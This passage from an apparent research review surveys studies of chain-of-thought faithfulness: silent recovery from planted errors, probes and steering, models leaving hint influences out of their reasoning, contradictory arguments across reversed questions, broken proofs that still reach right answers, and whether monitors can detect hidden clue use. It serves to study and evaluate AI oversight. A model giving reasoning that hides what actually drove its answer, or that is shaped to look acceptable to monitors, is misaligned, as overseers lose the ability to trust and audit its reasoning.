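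In the first experiment, they made a number too high by either 1 or 101. All three models recovered more often from the larger error. In the second, they replaced ten characters in the text before the error with random ones, leaving the numbers alone. They expected a sloppy text to make the models more alert to mistakes, and all three did recover more often. But explicit and silent recoveries didn't change in the same way:

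| Change | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of 101 instead of 1 | Explicit up, silent down | Explicit slightly down, silent well up | Explicit slightly up, silent well up |
| Random characters before the error | Explicit up, silent down | Explicit slightly down, silent up | Explicit slightly down, silent up |

The difference between the two kinds of recovery was statistically significant in every case except Llama 3's response to random characters.

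Yee and colleagues infer that separate mechanisms produce explicit and silent recovery. They reason that if one process produces two behaviours, a change that affects the process should affect both. They borrow this argument from psychology, where Schnider's team used similar reasoning to separate spontaneous from provoked confabulation.

Suppose a single process detects errors, and the model mentions half of the errors detected. If the model recovers from 40 of 100 small errors, it should mention 20 of them and recover from the other 20 silently. If it recovers from 60 of 100 large errors, the split should be 30 and 30. A split of 50 mentioned and 10 silent would count against this account.

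A single process could also produce that split if the model mentioned only the most noticeable errors. Larger errors would then turn some silent recoveries into explicit ones, as seems to have happened with GPT-4. This explanation doesn't fit Claude 3 Opus, which recovered silently more often and explicitly slightly less often when the error was larger. The case for two mechanisms is therefore reasonable but indirect, because the evidence comes from the models' text and not their internal activations.

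A third experiment, with GPT-4 only, varied the kind of error. In the egg problem, a copying error would be to write that Janet bakes with five eggs when the number in the question is four. A calculation error would be 3 + 4 = 6. A repeated error would use the wrong 6 again in a later step, making the text consistent with itself. GPT-4 explicitly corrected copying errors most often, since it could check them against the earlier text, and repeated errors least often. The rate of silent recovery varied less across the three kinds of error.

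The researchers also asked the models to be "careful to notice and fix any mistakes". All three then made explicit corrections more often, but total recoveries rose only slightly in GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus and not detectably in Llama 3. The instruction seems mainly to have made models mention errors they would have recovered from anyway.

### Wrong thinking, right answer

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, looked for silent recovery in reasoning models without labelling every step. They had GPT-5 write the opening of a chain of thought, ending it with a wrong calculation, and placed this opening at the start of the model's thinking. An automatic checker then separately compared the conclusion of the thinking and the final answer with the answer key.

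They tested Qwen3-4B and three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Distillation trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one. When R1 32B continued from 3 + 4 = 6 in the egg problem, it concluded in its thinking that Janet makes $20. In its final answer, it added 3 and 4 again, got 7 and gave the correct answer, $18.

On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems, the R1 models recovered from the error only in the final answer 55% to 77% of the time and corrected it in their thinking in fewer than 6% of cases. Qwen3-4B recovered only in the final answer 20.1% of the time and corrected its thinking 42.7% of the time. On the harder MATH500 problems, it corrected its thinking 81.9% of the time.

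These categories differ from those in the GPT-4 study. The checker looked only at the end of the thinking, so a model that fixed the sum partway through without saying so would count as having corrected itself openly. The recoveries in the final answer are also only partly silent, since they don't mention a mistake, but someone who reads both the thinking and the answer can see that one gives $20 and the other $18.

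GSM8K is public, so the models might have memorised its answers. To test this, Phan and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite the problems with new names and numbers. For example, Janet's 16 eggs became 30 oranges, and the answer changed to $16. The models might also solve the problem again from the question instead of using their thinking, so the researchers hid the question before the models gave their final answer. In another version, they made the answer begin with "Based on my thinking above". The table shows how often a right answer followed wrong thinking.

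| Version of the test | Qwen3-4B | R1 8B | R1 14B | R1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 20.1% | 55.1% | 77.4% | 74.0% |
| Rewritten problems | 48.7% | 68.5% | 71.2% | 71.6% |
| Question hidden | 12.1% | 41.4% | 62.0% | 66.8% |
| Answer refers back to the thinking | 12.2% | 31.6% | 55.3% | 62.6% |
| Thinking ends at the planted error | 80.5% | 67.3% | 77.6% | 80.1% |

The rewritten problems are good evidence that the models weren't relying on memorised answers. The other controls show that models can recover from the error without seeing the question, but Phan and colleagues go further and conclude that a hidden mechanism detects the error. With the question hidden, the thinking still contains "3 + 4 = 6" and the 16 eggs, so a model could redo the sum from those numbers without detecting the error.

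The last row fits that simpler explanation. When the thinking stopped right after the planted error, the models had to work out nearly all of the solution in the final answer, and they recovered at least as often as in the original test.

### Following errors on harder tasks

Models may not need a correct chain of thought on GSM8K because the problems are easy for them. Jia and Mu compared GSM8K with two benchmarks on which Gemma 2 9B, an older Google model, is less accurate. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard has puzzles and other reasoning tasks.

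They took chains of thought that had led to right answers and altered a step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. On GSM8K, they changed a number or an operation, such as plus to minus. On the other two benchmarks, they inserted false statements, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct. This gave them 21,238 continuations from Gemma, and they repeated the test on smaller samples from two other models.

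| Benchmark | Gemma's normal accuracy | Errors Gemma propagated | Errors Llama 3.1 8B propagated | Errors DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B propagated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Gemma propagated a larger share of errors where its accuracy was lower. This also held within MMLU, where every question has the same format. Gemma propagated 7.5% of the errors in high-school psychology and 52.2% in college mathematics.

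The comparison with GSM8K is less direct because the errors planted there were numerical. Jia and Mu therefore also planted false statements in GSM8K, and Gemma followed only 6.5% of them. When they altered numbers in the multistep arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard, Gemma followed 64.5% of the errors. So the low rate on GSM8K isn't just a result of planting numerical errors.

In the study's statistical model, difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of error for 0.8%. The second figure understates how much the kind of error can matter. On multistep arithmetic, Gemma propagated 64.5% of the altered numbers but only 18.6% of the false statements. A tester should therefore plant errors in the part of the work that the task depends on.

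The size of a numerical error made little difference. Errors made by adding 1 to a number and errors made by doubling it had propagation rates within two points of each other, both on GSM8K and on multistep arithmetic. This is consistent with the GPT-4 study, because an error of 101 stands out far more than a doubled number in a problem about eggs.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B may have lower rates because its training as a reasoning model taught it to check its work. But Jia and Mu altered only the steps it wrote after its thinking. If the thinking was still in its context, the model could have copied the right answer from there.

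Errors near the start propagated more often. Gemma propagated 33.5% of the errors planted a quarter of the way through the reasoning and 22.5% of those planted three quarters of the way through, partly because more steps follow an early error and can build on it.

Even so, a wrong result at the very end can mislead a model. In one example from *Process or Result?* (Cui, Hooi and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek-R1 had correctly multiplied 38,697,082 by 4,133,991. The researchers changed one digit of the product and pasted the reasoning into a new prompt as the model's previous thought. The model then set up the final addition correctly but gave the altered product as the sum. It had in effect made the arithmetic fit the number in its context, a form of coherence repair.

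Cui and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on a handful of word problems. In every case they scored, DeepSeek-R1 adopted the altered result and o3-mini did not. DeepSeek-R1 stopped adopting it when a prefill made it begin by rejecting its previous thinking. The sample is too small to give a reliable rate, and pasted reasoning isn't the same as a prefilled chain of thought.

### Who counts as having corrected the error

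A wrong answer usually shows that an error in the reasoning has propagated. When the model recovers from an error, whether the recovery counts as explicit or silent depends on how the judge defines a correction. Jia and Mu had Claude Haiku classify 15,336 recoveries by Gemma under four sets of instructions, and the share classed as silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%.

In one borderline case, the planted step wrongly evaluates "not true" as true. The model then computes with the right value, false. Under the instructions used for the main results, doing so counted as a correction, even though the model never mentions the error in its text.

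Two people then labelled 500 continuations without seeing the judge's labels. They agreed with each other 97.4% of the time, but with the paper's labels only 76% of the time. Of 119 continuations labelled as self-corrections in the paper, they classed 86 as silent recoveries. The strictest definition of a correction came closest to their judgement. Anyone running this test should therefore count a correction as explicit only if the text mentions the error, and check a sample by hand.

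Propagation is the most reliable count, and the two people always agreed about it. But they judged 14 of 35 supposed propagations from BIG-Bench Hard to be silent recoveries in which the software had misread a correct answer. In a random sample of 60 continuations from all three benchmarks, the propagation rate on BIG-Bench Hard fell from 44% by the paper's labels to 24% by theirs. That was still higher than on MMLU (15%) or GSM8K (0%), but the sample is too small to give precise rates.

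### Errors that models make themselves

Planting errors is convenient because the tester knows where they are, but models handle their own errors differently. Phan and colleagues also ran their four models on GSM8K without planted errors. Only 0.2% to 1.9% of runs had thinking that ended in a wrong answer followed by a correct final answer.

Most of those runs had no error to recover from, so it is fairer to count only the runs in which the thinking ended in a wrong answer. The final answer was right in roughly 5% to 11% of these, still far below the 55% to 77% that the R1 models reached with planted errors.

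A likely reason is that the planted errors are ones the models wouldn't normally make. R1 32B can add 3 and 4, so it can correct a planted mistake in that sum when it writes the final answer. If it gets a problem wrong by itself, it may have misread the question or not know the method, and writing the final answer won't fix either problem.

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) found the same difference when they tried to teach models to correct themselves. They trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to multiply four-digit numbers and solve 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the training examples contained planted errors, each followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. They trained the models to predict the admission and the correction, but not the error.

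The extra training barely improved accuracy on multiplication. On Sudoku, it raised accuracy by about ten points for two of the models and not at all for the third. To find out why it helped so little, the researchers cut solutions off just after an error and checked whether the model's next step reported a mistake. Some errors came from the software that had made the training examples, and others from a version of the same model trained only on correct solutions.

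| Model and task | Planted errors recognised | Model-made errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3 1B, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Even in the best case, recognising an error often didn't lead to fixing it. Qwen corrected 99% of the planted multiplication errors but only 40% of the model-made ones. Sometimes it flagged a mistake and then repeated the wrong result.

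The software that planted the errors could produce the kind that models make. On multiplication, it exactly reproduced at least 95% of the models' wrong steps when given 10,000 tries at each. Wu and colleagues conclude that the context of an error matters as well as its form. Software might put a wrong carry into a sum the model would have got right, whereas a model that made the wrong carry itself may get the same result when it checks.

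The models were very small and the tasks narrow, but the study shows why passing an error-injection test doesn't prove that a model can find its own errors. A stronger test would be to collect the model's real mistakes, cut each solution off just after its first wrong step, and measure how often the model recovers. This takes more work because someone has to find that step in each solution.

### Reading errors from hidden states

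Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, searched models' hidden states for signs of reasoning errors that the models had made on their own, rather than planted errors. They trained a probe on chains of thought for 100 maths problems to predict from the hidden state at the last token whether the answer was wrong.

On 200 new problems, the probe had an AUROC of about 0.95 for Qwen2.5-3B. Sampling five answers and measuring their agreement scored 0.82, and the model's stated confidence scored 0.67. On a scale of 1 to 5, the model rated its confidence at 4.87 on average when it was right and 4.55 when it was wrong. The probe scored lower for the other four models tested on new problems, with AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.85.

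In a smaller test, a probe on the first reasoning step had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that used the words of that step. Yuan and colleagues infer that the model detects its errors from the start and conceals them. But their text classifier relied mainly on word frequency, so it could easily miss a faulty argument that a careful reader would see. The probe may also be detecting only that the problem is hard for the model.

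To control for difficulty, they sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. In several models, the wrong solutions got higher error scores. The difference was small for Qwen2.5-14B. For a distilled R1 model, the right solutions got higher error scores, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Another experiment suggests that problem difficulty explains much of the probe's success. The researchers sampled 12 solutions to each problem and kept the one with the lowest error score. For Qwen2.5-3B, the chosen solution was right 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for the most common answer. At least one of the 12 solutions was right for 88% of the problems. A probe can be good at predicting which problems a model will get wrong but still be poor at choosing between solutions to the same problem.

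The researchers also asked the models to revise their solutions. Accuracy fell by three points when the models revised every solution, and rose by only one point when they revised just those known to be wrong.

### Can researchers use the signal to fix errors?

Steering adds a chosen direction to a model's hidden states while it writes:

new state = old state + α × direction

α sets the strength of the steering, and a negative α reverses its direction. Three of the studies used steering to try to change how models handle errors, and their results differed.

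| | Phan and colleagues | Jia and Mu | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | Planted | Planted | The models' own |
| Models steered | Reasoning models, 4B to 32B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 3B and 7B |
| What the direction separates | Recoveries after a planted error from ordinary correct runs | Error propagation from recovery | Wrong solutions from right ones |
| Effect of steering | More recoveries | Almost none with one direction | At most four points more accuracy |

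Phan and colleagues got the clearest effect. On GSM8K problems with planted errors, steering raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 77% to nearly 90%, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it to just above 50%. Steering in the first direction also helped models find errors in other people's solutions, though it raised overall accuracy on one such test by only about two points. Steering with the model's representation of the word "wrong" instead had small and inconsistent effects.

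It's less clear what their direction represents. The words most closely associated with it include "Wait", "Nope" and "Actually", which suggests a tendency to reconsider. But a probe trained to tell the recovered runs from ordinary ones also classed about two thirds of the failed recoveries as recoveries, so it must have been responding partly to the planted error itself.

On ordinary benchmarks with nothing planted, steering raised accuracy in 7 of 16 comparisons, left it unchanged in 7 and lowered it in 2. The largest gain on GSM8K was Qwen3-4B's, from 57.7% to 62.9%. This gain is hard to interpret because elsewhere in the same paper the model scores 96% on GSM8K without steering.

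Jia and Mu could predict with 86.2% accuracy from Gemma's hidden states whether it would propagate an error, but they mostly couldn't change the outcome. Across 11,556 generations, steering along one direction worked no better than steering along a random one. They changed the outcome in 14 of 57 cases of error propagation when they steered along eight directions at once at the strongest setting. Steering hardly changed silent recoveries.

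Yuan and colleagues subtracted the direction that marked wrong solutions. This raised accuracy by at most three points for the 3B model and four for the 7B model, and at the strongest setting the 3B model lost six points. They also tried replacing the hidden states of wrong solutions with those of right ones, or blending the two. With an equal blend, the 3B model's accuracy fell from 65% to zero.

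The researchers conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it can be used to detect errors but not to correct them. The blending experiment only weakly supports this, because hidden states from a different text could disrupt the model whatever they represent. In the same tests, subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, although judging by the percentages, this was probably only about two more right answers out of 15.

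The three sets of results can all be true. Pushing a reasoning model to reconsider can help when the error is a simple sum that it can redo. It may not help much when the model lacks the method or would make the same mistake again. Steering away from the signal of an error doesn't supply the missing step. Gemma's planted errors were also often false statements, which a model can't always check by redoing a sum.

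That explanation is untested, since the studies differ in their models, errors and steering directions. A fairer comparison would steer the same reasoning models with all three kinds of direction, first on planted errors and then on their own errors.

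## What fluent reasoning is evidence of

Fluent reasoning is weak evidence that an answer is right, because models write it almost as readily for wrong answers as for right ones. It can be good evidence of how a model reached its answer, but mainly when the model couldn't have reached it without writing the steps down. Even then, the text can leave out something that influenced the answer.

### Valid, responsible and right

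A reader can ask whether a written argument is valid (whether its conclusion follows from its premises), whether it produced the answer, and whether the answer is right. Suppose the property manager asks how much Hartwell pays in a year. The lease gives $1,540 a month, so the right answer is $18,480. In each of these invented cases, only one of the three things is true:

| What the model writes | Where its answer came from | Valid argument | Produced the answer | Right answer |
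|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Her rent is $1,600 a month, so she pays 12 × $1,600 = $19,200." | An old budget in the file | Yes | No | No |
| "Her rent is $1,540 a month, so she pays 12 × $1,540 = $18,840." | The faulty multiplication | No | Yes | No |
| "12 × $1,540 = $18,840, so she pays $18,480." | A correct ledger in the file | No | No | Yes |

A valid argument from true premises guarantees a correct answer, no matter how the model reached it. If the manager has checked the rent in the lease and redone the multiplication, she doesn't need to know whether the model did the same calculation internally. Faithfulness matters more when she wants to know why the model gave its answer. For example, if it advises her to reject a tenant's application, she may want to know whether the applicant's name affected the advice.

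Faithful reasoning also isn't necessarily the reasoning that produced the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) uses "post-hoc" for reasoning that a model writes after its conclusion is already settled. Such reasoning can still describe accurately how the model reached the conclusion, and a chain of thought can be unfaithful even when the answer depends on it.

### How much fluency is worth

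The value of a sign depends on how much more often it accompanies right answers than wrong ones. This is the likelihood ratio:

odds after seeing the sign = odds before × (share of right answers with the sign / share of wrong answers with the sign)

Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, and its reasoning is fluent for 98% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. That makes 686 right answers and 270 wrong ones with fluent reasoning, so an answer with fluent reasoning has about a 72% chance of being right, barely more than the 70% for all answers. Suppose also that 95% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones pass some check. That leaves 665 right answers and 60 wrong ones, so an answer that passes has about a 92% chance of being right.

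| Sign | Likelihood ratio | Chance the answer is right if the sign is present | Chance if it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent reasoning | 1.09 | 72% | 32% |
| Passing the check | 4.75 | 92% | 13% |

Muddled reasoning is a much stronger warning here than fluent reasoning is a reassurance, but only 44 of the 1,000 answers are muddled. The manager also can't count fluency, detail and a confident tone as three separate pieces of evidence, because they usually occur together. The mirage study showed that models can produce all three about an image that nobody attached.

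### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

Much of the case against trusting written reasoning comes from experiments that push a model towards an answer and then check whether its reasoning mentions the push. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, describes an early one from 2023, in which Turpin and colleagues reordered multiple-choice options in the prompt so that the correct choice was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The models' explanations never mentioned the ordering and instead gave detailed reasons for the wrong answers.

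According to the essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, these experiments show that a question can affect the answer without going through the written reasoning. A feature of the question changed the answer even though it never appeared in the reasoning.

Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models a hint by stating an answer outright in the prompt. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the supplied answer only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

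Newer models acknowledge hints more often, but the rate depends heavily on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) used five kinds and counted only cases in which the hint had influenced the answer. Average acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.8% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 74.6% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Across the models, the average was 73.8% for hints about how a grader would score the answer, but only 34.2% for pressure to be consistent. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged the grader hints 96.4% of the time and hints that invited it to agree with someone 24.2% of the time. A model's overall faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence of how often it acknowledges a particular influence.

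### Good arguments for contradictory answers

Few real prompts contain planted hints, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) looked for unfaithful reasoning in prompts without them. The researchers asked ordinary factual questions in two opposite versions, each in a separate conversation.

In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro, and whether the Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. The river is in India and the Salar is a salt flat in Argentina, so the answers are no and yes. The model got the first version right in 198 of 200 attempts, and in the paper's printed example it reasoned from the hemispheres. In 126 of 200 attempts at the reversed version, it answered no again, arguing instead that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different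 continents. Each argument sounds reasonable alone, but the model switched from one to the other. If it had reasoned from the hemispheres both times, it would have answered yes to the reversed version.

The researchers gave 15 models 4,834 such pairs and sampled ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards yes or no across that whole group of questions, and its errors went in the same direction.

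| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 0.04% |

These rates are from the ICML 2026 version. In earlier versions they ran from 3.2% to 19.6%, before the group removed more of the ambiguous questions. All the models are now old, and the newer ones didn't always do better than their predecessors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a rate of 0.45%, lower than that of the later Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking.

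Arcuschin and colleagues think that the wording of a question biases the model towards yes or no, and that the model then writes reasons to fit. Different wording might instead lead the model to recall different facts. In the typical model, about half of the unfaithful pairs involved only changed facts, such as a different release date for the same film. But in another 18%, the model changed its argument while keeping the same facts, which differences in recall can't explain. Probes could also partly predict the bias from the model's activations before the reasoning began. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't settled what causes what.

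Longer reasoning didn't always help. Raising the thinking budget of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens slightly increased the model's rate. The share of questions on which at least one response reached no answer fell from 27.1% to 6.5%. On some of these questions, the model admitted ignorance with the small budget but invented grounds for a yes or a no with the large one.

### Right answers from broken proofs

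The same paper looks at right answers with bad arguments. The researchers gave six models 215 problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition, and kept only the solutions with correct answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then judged whether each important step was illogical, and people reviewed the steps it flagged.

One problem asks for which positive whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. The answer is n = 1 only. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking found that n = 1 works, then tried one set of values for a, b and c with n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" there were no solutions for any n of 2 or more, though the text contains no such examination.

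A real proof is short. For n = 2, any solution would need a, b and c all to be divisible by 3, and for larger n they would all have to be even. Dividing them by 3 or 2 gives a smaller solution with the same property, but positive whole numbers can't keep getting smaller forever. Claude's conclusion is correct, but its argument would have supported a false claim equally well.

Memorised solutions probably don't explain all of these cases. The researchers also found cases on the 2024 exam, which came out after the models' training data ended, and confirmed 14 of 17 flagged solutions by hand. When they regenerated solutions to problems with confirmed shortcuts, 65% again contained a shortcut, compared with a baseline of 18.8%.

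DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet classed their own steps as illogical when asked in a separate conversation. This shows that they could recognise the errors when asked, but not that they recognised them while writing, so the researchers go too far in taking it as a sign that the models were aware of the errors. GPT-4 likewise rejected, in a new session, most of the false claims it had made to justify earlier wrong answers.

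### Why a chain of thought may not be an explanation

Barez and colleagues set three conditions for a faithful explanation. Its steps must be sound. The conclusion must depend on those steps, so that replacing one with its opposite would change the answer. The explanation must also disclose all the relevant causes, though not every internal computation. They argue that chains of thought often fail these conditions, and that readers trust them anyway because they look like human reasoning.

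The worry has some basis in how researchers use chains of thought. Barez and colleagues estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers involving chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did. They also cite work by Lindsey and colleagues on how Claude 3.5 Haiku does sums such as 36 + 59. The model combined a rough estimate of the total with other features for addition, but described a different method when asked how it had found the answer.

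However, requiring sound steps excludes some reasoning that accurately shows how a model reached its answer. If a model writes 12 × $1,540 = $18,840 and its answer really comes from that line, the reasoning fails the definition, even though it is the most useful reasoning the manager could get when looking for the error.

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University makes a more radical argument. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) trained transformers from scratch on problems paired with their solutions and the steps a formal solver took to find them. Because the steps followed strict rules, software could check them. Even models trained only on correct steps sometimes wrote invalid ones and still reached the right solution.

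The researchers then trained models on corrupted examples, in which the steps had nothing to do with the problem. These models did about as well as those trained on correct steps, and better on problems unlike the training set. Intermediate tokens can evidently improve a model's answers even if their apparent meaning is irrelevant to the problem. But these models were trained only on solver records, not ordinary language, so the result doesn't show that the English sentences of a large language model work the same way.

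### When a model has to write its steps down

The opposing case, made by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), starts from the transformer's architecture. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and as it computes a token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from a late layer can get back to the early layers only if the model writes a token that reflects it and then reads that token. A calculation with more consecutive steps than the layers allow must therefore pass through the text.

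This doesn't guarantee that people can understand the text. Korbak and colleagues accept that a model could in principle use words with private meanings, but they expect ordinary meanings by default because models learn from human writing before developers train them to reason. Valmeekam and Kambhampati's models skipped the training on human writing, so the two positions are more compatible than they look.

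A model may also write out reasoning it doesn't strictly need. Korbak and colleagues call this a propensity to think out loud and consider it useful but less dependable, because training could remove it without making the model less capable.

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested the argument about necessity. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B maths problems that were too hard for them, along with a clue to the answer. The answers were whole numbers rather than multiple-choice options, so a model that got one right had almost certainly used the clue.

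Some of the 131 clues stated the answer outright, while others required the model to work it out. In one of the harder clues, a note attached to some code gave the expected answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The phrase has 54 characters, so the answer is 4,056. METR measured whether a model could work out each clue without writing anything first, and treated written reasoning as necessary if the model gave the right answer a probability of 1% or less.

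METR also separated two standards of faithfulness. The strict one requires the reasoning to acknowledge the clue, while the relaxed one requires only that it show all the main steps. METR illustrates the difference with a clue that reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". An imaginary model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, gets 16, adds 7 and answers 23. The dream is a confabulation, but a reader can still follow the arithmetic and see that this calculation has nothing to do with the maths problem.

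Models often failed the strict standard, even with difficult clues. By the relaxed standard, METR found only three plausible failures in 21,272 runs where the clue needed written reasoning. OpenAI's o3, which saw the problem and the reasoning but not the clue, detected 99.3% of the cases where a model used the clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the solutions that didn't use it. It did almost as well when the clue was trivial.

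These results are impressive, with two reservations. The models usually ignored the clues, so METR wrote an unnatural prompt that made them use the clues reliably. That prompt may also have made the models mention the clues more often. Also, if a model used a hidden clue in only 1% of its solutions, about four in five of the detector's alarms would be false.

### Nudged reasoning

A model's written reasoning can be what produces its answer even if it doesn't mention a hint that influenced it. Reasoning involves many small choices, such as which fact to bring up or whether to recheck a doubtful step, and a hint can make each of them slightly more likely to go one way. In an invented example, a model weighs 21 considerations and follows the majority. Without a hint, each consideration is equally likely to favour either of two answers. If a hint raises the chance for one answer to 55% at every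 point, the model will pick that answer 68% of the time instead of 50%. No single step looks strange, and the steps still produce the answer. The model may leave out the hint because mentioning it wouldn't help solve the problem.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found evidence for this kind of influence, mostly in small models. They repeated the usual hint tests, in which at least 80% of the affected answers came with reasoning that didn't mention the hint. They then replaced that reasoning with three dots, which changed more than 20% of the answers in many of the tests and 60% in one. The reasoning had therefore contributed to those answers even though it omitted the hint. A separate analysis found that part of the hint's effect passed through the written reasoning.

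Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much apparent unfaithfulness is really incompleteness, since a short text can't include everything that affected a large computation. As further support, they sampled many chains of thought for each question and estimated the chance that at least one would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B with 16 samples. More samples barely raised the chance for two less natural kinds of hint.

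The sampling result is weaker than it sounds. If each chain of thought had a 15% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it 93% of the time, but someone reading a single chain would see it mentioned only 15% of the time.

The nudging account makes deliberate deception a less likely explanation, but it gives readers little reassurance, because a slanted argument made of ordinary steps is harder to spot than an obvious fabrication.

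### Does a harder task produce fuller reasoning?

If a model's written steps show what it is doing whenever it needs them, it should leave fewer influences on its answer unmentioned when tasks are harder. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families, each with at most 31 billion parameters.

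They measured influence by adding or removing one attribute of a case. Suppose a model diagnoses a patient correctly in 50% of attempts when the record states the patient's sex and in 40% when it doesn't. The attribute must then have influenced at least

(50 − 40) / 50 = 20%

of the right diagnoses. A complete account would mention its influence at least that often. The researchers counted the reasoning as necessary only if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the answer without it, which rules out an answer that the model had ready from the start.

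On a difficult diagnosis task, sex influenced at least 19% of the right answers that needed reasoning, and one clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never mentioned either influence.

This result need not contradict METR's, because the two studies made different things difficult. METR's models had to work out the clue itself in writing. In the diagnosis task, the model needed written steps to reach a diagnosis, but it could take the patient's sex into account at any point without writing about it. Reasoning on a hard task can therefore leave out some influences on the answer. Whether it mentions a particular influence seems to depend on whether using that influence takes several steps of its own. Bürger and colleagues expect reasoning to become informative when it does, but their experiments didn't test this.

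Some omissions are harmless. A doctor may not bother to write that a patient's sex made one diagnosis more likely. But if a model leaves this out, anyone auditing it for bias would need to know, and they couldn't find out by reading its reasoning.

### What training rewards

Developers usually reward reasoning models for right answers, not for the reasoning that leads to them. Korbak and colleagues think this makes the reasoning somewhat more trustworthy than ordinary output, because nothing directly pushes it to look good. If developers start to reward reasoning for seeming safe or tidy, a model may learn to write reasoning that earns the reward regardless of how it reached the answer. Training can also affect the reasoning indirectly, because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the final answer, and developers train the final answer to please people.

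The available comparisons fit this view but don't prove it, because the models compared differ in much more than how developers rewarded their reasoning. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models were significantly more likely than other models to mention cues that influenced their answers, and suggests that rule-based rewards may be the cause. On the Putnam problems, unfaithful shortcuts were about 17 points less common in reasoning models than in their ordinary counterparts.

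Training can also directly increase how often models admit what influenced them. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a fine-tuning method for this that reduced undetected cases from 88% to 6%. Such training is useful if the admissions are accurate, but Zaman and Srivastava warn that developers might end up training models to mention hints rather than to reflect their reasons. A model could then pass a hint test without revealing its actual reasons.

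### Natural and artificial prompts

The hint experiments found that models often left out what had influenced them, while most models contradicted themselves on only a small share of the reversed questions. These rates have different denominators, so the gap between them doesn't show that unfaithful reasoning is mostly a product of artificial prompts. The hint studies count only answers that the hint influenced, while Arcuschin and colleagues count all 4,834 pairs, including the many on which a model had no lean. Their method also catches only influences strong enough to produce a contradiction, so it would miss a model whose lean happened to favour the right answer in both versions.

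In a hint test, the researcher already knows what to look for in the reasoning. The diagnosis study used natural prompts, where nobody had planted an influence, so finding one took many runs with and without each attribute. A reader with only one text can't make that comparison.

### Informative, for now

For safety researchers, the practical question is often how well someone reading a model's reasoning and output can detect a particular kind of behaviour, which is called monitorability. Unfaithful reasoning can still reveal the behaviour, as with METR's clues, and faithful reasoning can fail to reveal it. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied models that analysed computer code for security flaws. Changing one pattern of activation linked to a reasoning step altered 15 of 59 verdicts, compared with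 5 to 11 for random patterns, so the step had some connection to the answer. But a jury of three models that was given the correct answer still graded the analyses less accurately than a rule that called every one correct.

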